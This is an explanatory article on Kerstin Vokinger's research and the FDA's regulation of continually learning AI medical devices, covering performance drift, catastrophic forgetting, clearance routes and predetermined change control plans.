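# Kerstin Vokinger on continually learning AI medical devices and the FDA action plan

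## Vokinger's work and the problem of software that keeps learning

Much new medical software relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these programs can keep learning after hospitals start to use them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, traditionally reviews a finished product before it goes on sale. That practice is poorly suited to a program that changes itself in use. Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger, a professor of law and medicine in Zurich, has argued since 2019 for lifecycle oversight, meaning regulation that continues after approval, through a device's updates and use. Several of her papers appeared in the months after the FDA published an action plan for such software in January 2021.

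Vokinger studied law and medicine at the same time at the University of Zurich. She passed the bar examination in 2014 and the medical board examination in 2015, then earned a master of laws at Harvard, according to her official University of Zurich CV, *Prof. Dr. iur. et Dr. med. Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger, LL.M*. She has held a chair for Regulation in Law, Medicine and Technology at Zurich since 2022 and another at ETH Zurich, the federal technical university, since 2024. She also advises authorities and international organisations, according to *Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that lists the same two professorships.

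Three co-authors appear repeatedly in this work. Aaron Kesselheim belongs to the Program on Regulation, Therapeutics, and Law at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, where Vokinger was a postdoctoral fellow from 2016 to 2018. Thomas Hwang worked at a University of Zurich laboratory for technology, markets and regulation when he and Vokinger first wrote on the subject together. Stefan Feuerriegel has held posts at ETH Zurich and LMU Munich.

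### The papers in order

The case for lifecycle oversight begins with *Lifecycle Regulation of Artificial Intelligence– and Machine Learning–Based Software Devices in Medicine* (Hwang, Kesselheim and Vokinger, 2019), published in the medical journal JAMA in November 2019. The article responded to two recent events, both described in its opening lines, which Wonder (2019) reposted. In 2018 the FDA had cleared the first AI program to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation, a test for eye damage from diabetes. In April 2019 the agency had announced that it was reviewing how to regulate such software. The article proposed oversight throughout the life of the technology, so that makers can improve a device while regulators keep it safe.

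In early 2021, Vokinger and two Zurich colleagues followed with a survey that counted the AI devices on sale in the United States and Europe. In June 2021, Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim published a two-page comment in The Lancet Digital Health, *Continual Learning in Medical Devices: FDA's Action Plan and Beyond*. Gilbert (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, later cited it for the prospect that health-care tools could learn from continuous use and retrain themselves "on the job". Vokinger and her co-authors later cited it for the idea that continual learning might reduce a model's systematic errors. This account of Vokinger's views is based on the companion works, not on the comment itself.

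Vokinger and her coauthors cite their own paper of August 2021 (Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim, 2021). *Mitigating bias in machine learning for medicine* defines bias as systematic errors in how a model classifies or predicts for some groups of patients. It goes through the stages of building a model, from collecting data to clinical use, and proposes remedies at each. One example is a commercial algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because less money is spent on Black patients with the same level of need, the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. The paper mentions continual learning as a possible remedy in a single sentence and reports no test of it. Still, the sentence shows that Vokinger thinks learning after approval may help patients, and her proposals aim to allow it.

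In September 2021, Vokinger and Gasser compared the two jurisdictions in *Regulating AI in medicine in the United States and Europe*. The fullest statement came in March 2022 with Vokinger's chapter *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, in the book *The Future of Medical Device Regulation*. The chapter describes how AI devices reach the market in the United States and Europe, criticises the evidence behind them, and recommends a list of software changes that need no new review, with regular checks as the software evolves.

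### Locked and adaptive algorithms

A locked algorithm gives the same output each time it receives the same input, until its maker changes it. If a locked program reads a chest scan and reports a 30 percent chance of cancer, it will report 30 percent for the same scan a year later. An adaptive (continually learning) algorithm changes its own behaviour in use, by a defined process of learning from new data, so its figure for that scan may well be different after a year. Both kinds can be products of machine learning, but a locked device does its learning before it is sold.

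Vokinger's chapter places locked and adaptive software at opposite ends of a spectrum, based on how much their updating depends on people. At the locked end, the maker's staff carry out and test each update by hand. At the adaptive end, software may do both without human help. Software that its maker retrains every few months and checks before release would fall in between. Systems also differ in how quickly they change. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, a review of gaps in the European rules, classifies systems as adaptive whether they update in real time or retrain periodically.

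When Vokinger began writing on the subject, there were almost no adaptive devices, and her argument was mostly about devices still to come. Benjamens, Dhunnoo and Meskó (2020), in *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*, reported that the devices cleared up to then used locked algorithms. An outsider would have trouble confirming this for each device because, according to Vokinger's chapter, the FDA's public summaries do not reveal whether a product's algorithm is locked or adaptive. Philips advertised its image-management system Illumeo as "adaptive", but the FDA's summary of the product does not use the word. An advertiser may mean something looser by it than a regulator would.

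### Three routes to the US market

Software counts as a medical device in the United States when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Regulators call it "software as a medical device" if it serves such a purpose without being part of a hardware device. AI products reach the market by the same three routes as other medical devices. The route depends mainly on risk, which the FDA grades from class I (lowest) to class III (highest).

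Premarket approval is the strictest FDA review pathway. It applies to most new class III devices, such as those that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury. The maker must give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective, which generally requires at least one prospective trial, a study that enrols patients and then tracks their outcomes.

510(k) clearance requires much less. The maker has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already sold, called the predicate. The comparison may include clinical data but doesn't have to.

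The de novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate and would otherwise be placed in class III by default. The maker can ask the FDA to put the device in class I or II, either straight away or after a failed 510(k) submission. If the FDA agrees, later products can use the device as a predicate.

Vokinger's main objection to 510(k) clearance is that small differences can add up over successive clearances. If device B resembles A, and C resembles B, the newest product may eventually have little in common with the first, even though the FDA found each step acceptable. The chapter's example is Arterys Oncology DL, which uses machine learning to help doctors diagnose liver and lung cancer. The FDA cleared it in 2018 through a chain of predicates going back to cardiac imaging software with no AI, which was cleared in 1998 as equivalent to devices on the market before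 1976. The 2018 clearance decision gives no information on clinical validation, and according to the chapter, such testing may never have taken place.

The example of Arterys Oncology DL shows how little a doctor may learn about a new function from a finding of equivalence, though it doesn't show that the software works badly. There is a precedent for this worry in metal-on-metal hip implants. The FDA cleared some of them without clinical studies, based on predicates that had not been shown to be safe and effective or were no longer on the market.

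The pattern has since weakened but persists. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, traced the predicates of the AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. Of 141 distinct predicates, 50 were not machine-learning devices. Most were recent, with a median of 2.2 years on the market. These figures cover only each device's immediate predicates, whereas the Arterys case depends on predicates further back in the chain.

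### How many devices, and by which route

According to Vokinger's chapter, the FDA cleared fourteen AI software products in 2017 and 2018. Most AI devices go through 510(k), and most of those on the US and European markets had needed no new clinical testing, according to the same chapter, which does not break the fourteen down by route.

Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021), in *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, found 222 such devices that the FDA had let onto the market between January 2015 and March 2020. Their yearly count rose from 9 in 2015 to 77 in 2019. They counted 99 for 2017 and 2018 together, compared with the chapter's fourteen. The difference probably has more to do with search methods than with the market. There is no agreed definition of AI, and the FDA's summaries often fail to mention it, so the team also searched news articles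 and makers' websites. They identified one product, a diagnostic aid called SnoreSounds, only because a news item said that it used neural networks, so any count from this period is best read as a minimum.

The evidence on the choice of route is much firmer. The table shows the survey alongside the 2024 figures from Almarie and colleagues and a longer tally in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*. Adding the columns together would be misleading because the periods overlap and the definitions differ.

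| Route | Muehlematter and colleagues, January 2015 to March 2020 | *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, November 1995 to June 2024 | Almarie and colleagues, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 204 | 924 | 159 |
| De novo | 15 | 22 | 9 |
| Premarket approval | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 222 | 950 | 168 |

In each column, more than nine in ten devices came through 510(k), which relies on comparison with an older product. Low risk explains part of this, but perhaps not all. Two of the three premarket approvals in the 2021 survey went to software that helps radiologists find breast cancer or other breast abnormalities, but MammoScreen, a product with a similar purpose, reached the market through 510(k).

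Europe has no central agency for devices. Private organisations known as notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk products, and their certificate, the CE mark, is valid across the participating countries. Muehlematter and colleagues found 240 AI devices with a CE mark. Of the 124 devices on sale in both markets, 80 had reached Europe first. The authors suggest that less rigorous evaluation in Europe may be one reason, but say the question needs more analysis.

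The totals have grown several times over since that survey. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* takes its first number from the FDA's list as of 5 December 2025. The agency updated the list again on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026), and a commercial guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), gives the new total as 1,614.

### Why a later change can require a new submission

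Whichever route a device takes, the FDA reviews a particular version of it. The maker tests that version or compares it with a predicate, and the agency bases its decision on the result. If the maker later changes the device, the tests or comparison may no longer apply. US rules therefore require makers to notify the FDA of changes to marketed devices, which the agency may review as a supplement to a premarket approval or as a new 510(k) submission.

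For most of the history of device regulation, manufacturers could manage this demand. Gilbert explains that regulators first wrote their rules for hardware, which moves in sequence from design through testing and approval to release. They later applied the same principles, largely unchanged, to software. The rules are workable for a locked algorithm because it changes only when its maker changes it, so the maker can prepare the paperwork for each new version.

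With an adaptive algorithm there may be no such moment. The program can drift away from the reviewed version in small steps that nobody at the company chose individually. Vokinger's chapter lists this as a further challenge for AI devices, because the outputs may come to differ from those the FDA reviewed. Submitting every step for review would also be impractical. Almarie and colleagues found that the median 510(k) review in 2024 took 151 days, and the median de novo review 372. A company that retrained its model every month and had to submit each version would have four more waiting by the time the FDA cleared the first. This is the worst case, since not every change needs a submission. Gilbert, writing with co-authors from several digital-health companies, similarly says that current rules cause minor problems for models that makers retrain occasionally and major ones for models that learn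 in real time or close to it.

A manufacturer can avoid the problem by locking the algorithm. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that European manufacturers may do this because EU rules contain no explicit provision for approving or monitoring self-learning software. Locking keeps the program identical to the version the regulator reviewed, but the patients, scanners and clinical habits around it can still change.

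## How a device's performance changes after approval

A medical AI device can get worse after approval because the conditions it is used in change or because the model itself changes. A locked algorithm is exposed only to the first risk until its maker updates it, while an adaptive algorithm is exposed to both, although its ability to change might also let it adjust to new conditions.

### A fixed model in a changing world

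In their August 2021 paper on bias, Vokinger and colleagues focus on domain shift, a difference between the patients or data used to train a model and those it is used on. Their example is a system built with data from US patients and then sold in other countries. The mismatch can exist from the first day of use. If it develops later, it is a form of drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters how well a model performs, even if the model itself is unchanged.

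The paper also warns of feedback loops, in which a model's outputs change clinical practice and so create a new bias. It gives no example, but one can occur with models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model's alerts can lead doctors to treat patients earlier and order different tests. Signs that used to precede sepsis may then stop predicting it, partly because the earlier treatment worked.

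Vokinger and her co-authors want three things monitored after authorisation: whether patients' sociodemographic characteristics still match the training data, whether patients have the same overall level of risk, and how accurate the predictions are overall and in subgroups. They say the system needs an update with new data if performance has degraded. They don't specify who should do the monitoring or how often.

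The level of risk matters because the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model has 90 percent sensitivity (it flags 90 percent of patients who have the disease) and 90 percent specificity (it clears 90 percent of those who don't). If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of its positive results are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 have the disease, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 98, so only about 16 percent of its positive results are correct. The model still distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones as well as before, but a doctor who trusts a positive result as much as before will be wrong far more often.

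Rotalinti and colleagues, reporting the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, divide drift into three types. In their notation, X is a model's inputs, y is the outcome it predicts, and P is a probability distribution.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The inputs, P(X) | A software update to a scanner alters its images |
| Target drift | How often the outcome occurs or how staff label it, P(y) | A pandemic raises the rate of pneumonia |
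| Concept drift | The relationship between inputs and outcome, P(y given X) | A new guideline changes the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes |

A fall in accuracy doesn't show which type of drift is responsible, and several can occur together. The sepsis feedback loop may involve all three. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first checking whether performance has deteriorated, then looking for changes in patients or measurements, and finally reviewing how staff label the disease. This helps rank the likely causes, but working out how much each contributes remains an open problem. The review classifies drift and gives examples, but it doesn't estimate how often drift affects devices on the market.

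### Two measured cases

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues studied a version trained on 2016 records. Using the same formula throughout, they compared the scores of more than 5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020 with hospital admissions and deaths by the following March. They counted the top tenth of scores as high risk, a threshold the agency uses in several of its operations.

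The share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent over the period. The share of high-risk flags that proved correct fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent. The false positive rate rose from 8.5 to 8.8 percent, which meant 18,288 more veterans were wrongly flagged.

Nearly all of the fall in the share of correct flags follows from the same arithmetic as in the illustration. The algorithm always flags a tenth of patients, so when fewer patients have bad outcomes, more of its flags are wrong. It caught about 48 percent of the bad outcomes at both the start and the end. The authors link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, but that may not be the whole explanation. The largest yearly fall in the share of correct flags, from about 18.4 to 15.7 percent, came with the scores of December 2019. The 90-day window for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was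 only beginning in the United States.

The study found a problem for managers, though it did not measure harm to patients. The agency tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, which barely changed, from 2.9 percent in 2018 to 2.8 percent in 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the share whom the algorithm had wrongly flagged rose from 61.2 to 69.1 percent, so the stable figure hid a change in the group it described.

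The second case comes from breast screening in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in 2023 without letting its results affect care. The team had used data from 2016 to set the threshold at which the AI would recall a woman for further tests. After about two weeks, it was recalling 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. The team adjusted the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent.

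Newer scanners may be part of the reason. In the team's older data, the AI recalled 10.9 percent of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3 percent of those scanned on an older one. Rotalinti and colleagues describe another breast-screening study in which a software update to the mammography equipment tripled the recall rate of an unchanged AI model. Testing before approval can easily miss such effects. According to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, most studies of screening AI use one site and one vendor's machine.

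The area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of accuracy, barely changed in either measured case. It was stable in the veterans' study and 0.98 in both the older and newer mammography data. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Because it measures only how well a model ranks patients, it can stay the same while the number of false alarms rises. This supports Vokinger's advice to track patients' risk as well as accuracy.

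### When the model itself changes

Learning from new patients introduces different problems. The best documented is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier when it is trained on new data. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, called weights. Training on new cases adjusts those weights, which can overwrite what the network learned from earlier cases. Lee and Lee (2020), in *Applications of continual learning machine learning in clinical practice*, explain that performance can then drop abruptly.

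Researchers have reproduced the effect with medical data. *Stable-Drift* (2025) examined models that classify COVID-19 from chest scans as the models were trained on one hospital's data and then another's. Replaying selected scans from earlier patients during training substantially reduced the forgetting. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) found forgetting in a range of medical language models, whatever order they learned their tasks in. It warns of "silent regressions", updates that improve results on new data but make the model worse at something it had already passed tests on. A company that tested an update only on its newest data would miss such a regression.

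The simplest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch on all the old and new data. Lee and Lee point out that this takes a lot of computing power, and that limits on patients' consent may prevent developers from reusing old records. Replaying old scans also requires storing them.

Retraining does not always make a model forget what it learned earlier. In *Robust by Design*, Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a model that classifies kidney images, with limits on how far any performance measure could fall. Its AUC stayed at 0.92 and its accuracy at 89 percent, so the new images neither measurably harmed nor significantly improved its performance. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large general-purpose models adapted to medical images, found that such models can retain earlier skills through a controlled series of tasks.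 It found no comparable evidence under real clinical drift, and no basis yet for preferring one updating method over another.

A model can also learn something false. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, recall a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because fewer of them had died in the training data. They had died less often because hospitals treated them more intensively, so a hospital that relied on the program might have withheld the care that kept them alive. Reviewers had a chance to find that error because it was in the original training data, but an adaptive device could learn a similar one after approval. Feedback loops make this more likely, since a model that retrains on patients whose treatment it has influenced may mistake the effect of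 treatment for low risk.

Hatherley and Sparrow also discuss data poisoning, in which an attacker feeds a system false data. They write that an attack on a locked model can affect only individual results, while an attack on an adaptive model can affect every later use.

### Copies that diverge between hospitals

Most discussion of adaptive devices concerns how they change over time, which Hatherley and Sparrow call diachronic evolution. They argue that researchers have neglected synchronic variation, the differences between copies of the same product at the same moment. If each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies will gradually diverge, and two hospitals could eventually get different answers from identical data.

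When each hospital's copy learns separately, monitoring takes more work because a finding about one copy may not hold for the others. A product that updates every month would produce 12 versions a year if all hospitals shared them, but 600 if 50 hospitals each had a separate copy. Each hospital would also have fewer patients on which to check its version. In the London study, 12 sites had 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 women, or about six per site. Even with the sites combined, Kelly and colleagues found drift hard to detect because results varied so much from week to week.

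Divergence also affects doctors and patients. A doctor who moves between hospitals may not know how far to trust the local copy, and a patient who changes hospitals may face different risks from the same product. Hatherley and Sparrow concede that doctors already cope with equipment that varies between workplaces, but argue that adaptive systems may change faster than doctors can adjust.

Hospitals could avoid divergence through federated learning, in which they jointly train one model without pooling their patients' records. This requires compatible data and computing equipment that some hospitals can't afford. A single shared model may also work less well for patients who differ from the majority. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore see a trade-off between consistency and local accuracy. Their argument is ethical because, when they wrote, no adaptive products had been approved in which they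 could measure divergence.

### The case for learning in use

If a locked model works badly for some group of patients, or if drift makes it less accurate, the problem will remain until its maker updates it, which makers seem to do rarely. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that makers reported updating only 2 percent of FDA-approved AI devices with new data. Some makers may have updated their devices without reporting it, but the figure suggests that many models remain as they were at approval.

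An adaptive model could correct itself sooner. Lee and Lee compare it to a clinician who learns from mistakes. Hatherley and Sparrow add that it could adjust to an individual's body or to a hospital's own patients, including minority groups under-represented in the original training data. Those groups might benefit if copies of the model diverge.

The case for updating devices is stronger than the case for letting them update themselves. In London, people moved a threshold without retraining the model, which corrected most of the excess recalls at one service and some at the other. Kolla and colleagues recommend retraining for large, lasting shifts. For small, frequent ones, they recommend recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs without changing its inner workings. They add that recalibration may not suit their own case because it usually leaves patients in the same order, so the same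 tenth of veterans would still be flagged.

To keep learning, a model also needs the right answers to learn from. Lee and Lee note that experts must label new images for a diagnostic model, which is slow, while the outcomes for a model that predicts deaths within three months aren't known until three months have passed. They consider both fairly safe to start with, provided that the predictions don't yet affect care. A model that chooses treatments is riskier, because a faulty version could harm patients and there is no separate data to test it on. Rotalinti and colleagues support updates under predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which regulators authorise in advance, but they say that methods for updating models safely and transparently are still immature.

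### Measuring learning and retention

Even a careful maker may find it hard to tell whether an update has worked. Test data need refreshing as patients change, so a higher score could mean a better model or merely easier cases. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose a way to separate the two. The authors are FDA scientists, though the paper does not represent the agency's policy. Their method is for models that makers retrain in distinct steps. It compares the old and new versions on both the old and new test data:

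- Learning = the new model's score on the new data, minus the old model's score on the new data.
- Potential = the old model's score on the old data, minus the old model's score on the new data.

Learning is the improvement from the update, and potential is the loss that would have occurred without it. The change a maker would ordinarily report, from the old model's score on old data to the new model's score on new data, equals learning minus potential. Suppose the reported score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero and the new cases were easier. If the old model still scores 0.6 on the new data, the whole improvement comes from the update.

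Retention is the new model's average score on all earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones. With the paper's settings, the latest of four earlier sets counts for about 46 percent of the average and the oldest for about 10 percent. Looking further back than the previous version is useful because, according to Vokinger's chapter, even anticipated changes can add up to an unexpected divergence.

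Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on a model that classifies X-rays, with an initial version and four updates. Each step used 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing, and the team repeated each experiment 25 times. They simulated drift by changing the mix of image sources and X-ray types. When one population gradually replaced another, learning kept pace with potential, and both performance and retention stayed fairly stable. The team then froze all but the model's final layer, which limited how much it could learn. Retention was again fairly stable, but learning never reached potential and performance gradually fell. In a faster shift across three populations, the best score came when potential was lowest, which suggests that the score reflected easier data more than a better model.

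The experiments leave out an important kind of drift, in which the disease becomes rarer, as bad outcomes did among the veterans. Every dataset had equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. The team also scored its models by AUC, which stayed stable in both the veterans' study and the London trial while false alarms rose. The formulas work with other scores, and a maker worried about false alarms would need to choose one that counts them.

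## The FDA's action plan and predetermined change control plans

Before a regulator can let a company update a device without a fresh review, it has to know what the company plans to change and how it will test the result. In April 2019, an FDA discussion paper proposed that makers could provide this information in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) submitted with the device. The plan's pre-specifications would set out what the maker expected to change through learning, and its algorithm change protocol would explain how the algorithm would change while staying safe and effective. In return, the FDA expected makers to be open about their updates and to monitor performance in use.

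In February 2020, before it had written any guidance on PCCPs, the FDA authorised the first heart-ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the user, and the maker's submission included a PCCP. The discussion paper drew hundreds of comments, and the agency responded to them in January 2021 with its *AI/ML Software as a Medical Device Action Plan*, which listed five actions.

| Action | What the FDA promised | What followed |
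|---|---|---|
| Regulatory framework | Draft guidance on PCCPs, if possible in 2021 | A draft in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024 |
| Good machine learning practice | Work with standards bodies and other groups towards shared practices | Ten guiding principles, issued jointly with the UK and Canadian regulators |
| Transparency | A public workshop on how labelling can inform users | A workshop in October 2021, then advice on labelling in the PCCP guidance |
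| Bias and robustness | Support for research on methods to find and remove bias and keep algorithms reliable | Continuing research, with no defined end product |
| Real-world performance | Support for voluntary pilots of monitoring in use | No binding general duty; the PCCP guidance leaves each maker to propose a monitoring plan |

The FDA delivered the first three actions, though the draft guidance came more than a year late. The last two are harder to judge because the plan gave them no deadline. In 2026, Burgon and colleagues proposed measures of learning and retention, which is the kind of research the fourth action called for.

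### From proposal to law

In December 2022, before the FDA had published its draft, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets a maker make changes that follow an authorised PCCP without a new 510(k) submission or a supplement to a premarket approval. It covers all kinds of device, with or without AI. It also lets the FDA require makers to meet performance standards for changes and to give notice if a device does not work as the plan intended.

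One provision is relevant to Vokinger's objection to long chains of predicates. If a company uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate, it must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan. Updates that the agency never reviewed individually therefore can't support another company's clearance. Once the FDA clears the updated device in a later 510(k) submission, that version can serve as a predicate too.

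The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued that December, gives the detailed advice. The advice is not binding, and makers can still submit each change separately. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, FDA officials explained that they had widened the draft from machine learning to AI in general, clarified the advice on automatic updates, and added recommendations on labels and on tracking a plan's versions. The version the agency reissued in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three-part structure for a plan.

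In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where regulators from different countries coordinate their rules, has also finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt PCCPs, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

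### What a plan contains

The 2019 paper's two parts survive under new names, and the guidance adds a third.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Typical examples are retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another model of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every copy of the device will receive them.

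The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers four matters:

- Data management: where new data will come from, who will label them, and how the maker will keep test data separate from training data.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data or signs of drift.
- Performance evaluation: the tests, the statistics and the pass mark, all fixed in advance.
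- Update procedures: how the maker will release the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The maker should test each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. If an update fails, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. The maker may run the test again only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. The maker also considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. This addresses Vokinger's concern about accumulated change, although the maker must complete the assessment before making any of the changes.

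### One plan from start to finish

The guidance's appendix gives several hypothetical examples. In one, intensive care software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms.

The maker states in the description of modifications that retraining should significantly reduce the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but the original might, for example, detect 90 percent of episodes, with a margin of two percentage points.

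The protocol must then specify how the maker will show that sensitivity has not fallen below 88 percent. A test score just above 88 percent wouldn't be enough, because it could be due to chance. Whether an update passes can therefore depend on the amount of test data. If the retrained model detects 90 percent of 500 episodes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 87.4 to 92.6 percent, and the update fails because the interval extends below 88 percent. With the same score on 1,000 episodes, the interval runs from about 88.1 to 91.9 percent, so the update passes and the maker may release it.

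The margin applies to the original device, so the total loss from repeated updates can't exceed it. If each version only had to stay within two points of the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity by ten points.

The example doesn't spell out the impact assessment. Under the general advice, the maker would have to weigh fewer false alarms against the chance of missing an unstable patient and check whether the retrained model might perform worse for some groups.

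The FDA reviews all this with the original device. Once it has authorised both, the maker collects the data, retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. In the appendix, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker updates the label, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without another submission.

In the appendix's next scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise that ability. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission, even though the model is no worse at its original task.

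### Changes that still need a submission

In another example, a maker of software that analyses skin lesions may extend it to new smartphones if the plan sets minimum standards for their cameras. The maker can't switch to heat-sensing cameras that the plan doesn't mention, or offer patients a version designed for doctors. Similarly, a maker of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays may make it more sensitive under its plan, but can't add detection of collapsed lungs.

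A maker has to follow the method agreed in its plan, even when the plan lists the change it is making. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker makes a listed change but has to use a different reference standard, the benchmark for deciding the right answer, so it needs a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

PCCPs don't cover changes too minor to need a submission. They also can't change a device's intended use. The FDA thinks most changes to the medical conditions or patients listed for a device would be too hard to judge in advance.

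### Automatic and local updates

The guidance covers adaptive algorithms as well as locked ones. The FDA says it will consider plans for software that updates itself, but it calls these plans more complex and advises makers to discuss them with the agency before submitting them. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on how far automatic updates can go.

*Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a presentation by an FDA official, listed what the agency would probably consider, starting with how specific the planned changes can be for an adaptive algorithm. This is the main difficulty, because a PCCP depends on describing changes in advance, while an adaptive algorithm is useful partly because it can respond to conditions nobody predicted. Guardrails may solve this problem. A maker might not know what a model will learn, but it could still promise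 that the software will reject any version with a sensitivity below 88 percent. That would require test data that are reliable at every update without a person checking them.

Makers may also propose updates that differ between sites, even though diverging copies cause problems. The plan must state which local conditions justify a local change, and the label should describe the version at each site. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model for patients with a particular condition and releases the update only at the hospitals where it applies.

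An experiment by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, supports the case for local versions. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from one of three US hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 cases from another. On average, retraining raised the AUC at the new hospital by 0.075 and lowered it at the original one by 0.176. When a model trained at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland was retrained on cases from a Boston hospital, its AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.883 on Boston scans but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 on Maryland scans.

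The team used a simple form of retraining with no protection against forgetting, so a manufacturer that added such protection might see a smaller drop in performance. Even so, the result suggests that a single shared update can improve a device's performance at one hospital while worsening it at another. Testing against the original device would reveal the drop only if the test data still included patients from the hospital where performance fell.

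### How much makers use the system

Wu and colleagues also measured how often makers retrained their devices before the guidance was final. They collected 567 FDA authorisations up to July 2023 and grouped them into 416 devices. They counted a new authorisation as an update if it came from the same manufacturer as its predicate, both products used AI, and both had the same FDA product code. By this measure, makers had updated 101 devices, but they reported retraining only six (1.4 percent of the 416) on new data. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a new task, such as finding fractures in more parts of the body.

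The number of retrained devices may be higher, because another 22 devices had model changes that the public documents didn't explain. The method also relies on new authorisations, so it would miss any retraining that didn't require one, including retraining under a PCCP. The authors suggest that companies have more to gain from advertising new features than from improving old models. Costs may matter too, since a maker must obtain and label new data before retraining, and a PCCP removes only the need for a new submission.

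Published counts of PCCPs differ. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, report that 15 AI devices had a PCCP by the end of 2024. Almarie and colleagues found 28 among the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 alone, or one in six. The total through 2024 can't be smaller than the count for that year, so the two teams must have used different definitions or one must have missed some plans. By either count, most AI devices had no PCCP.

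At least one maker has used its PCCP to retrain a device. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker also had to show that the update was not worse for subgroups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, so this case shows that a PCCP can work for planned retraining, but not whether one can work for software that updates itself.

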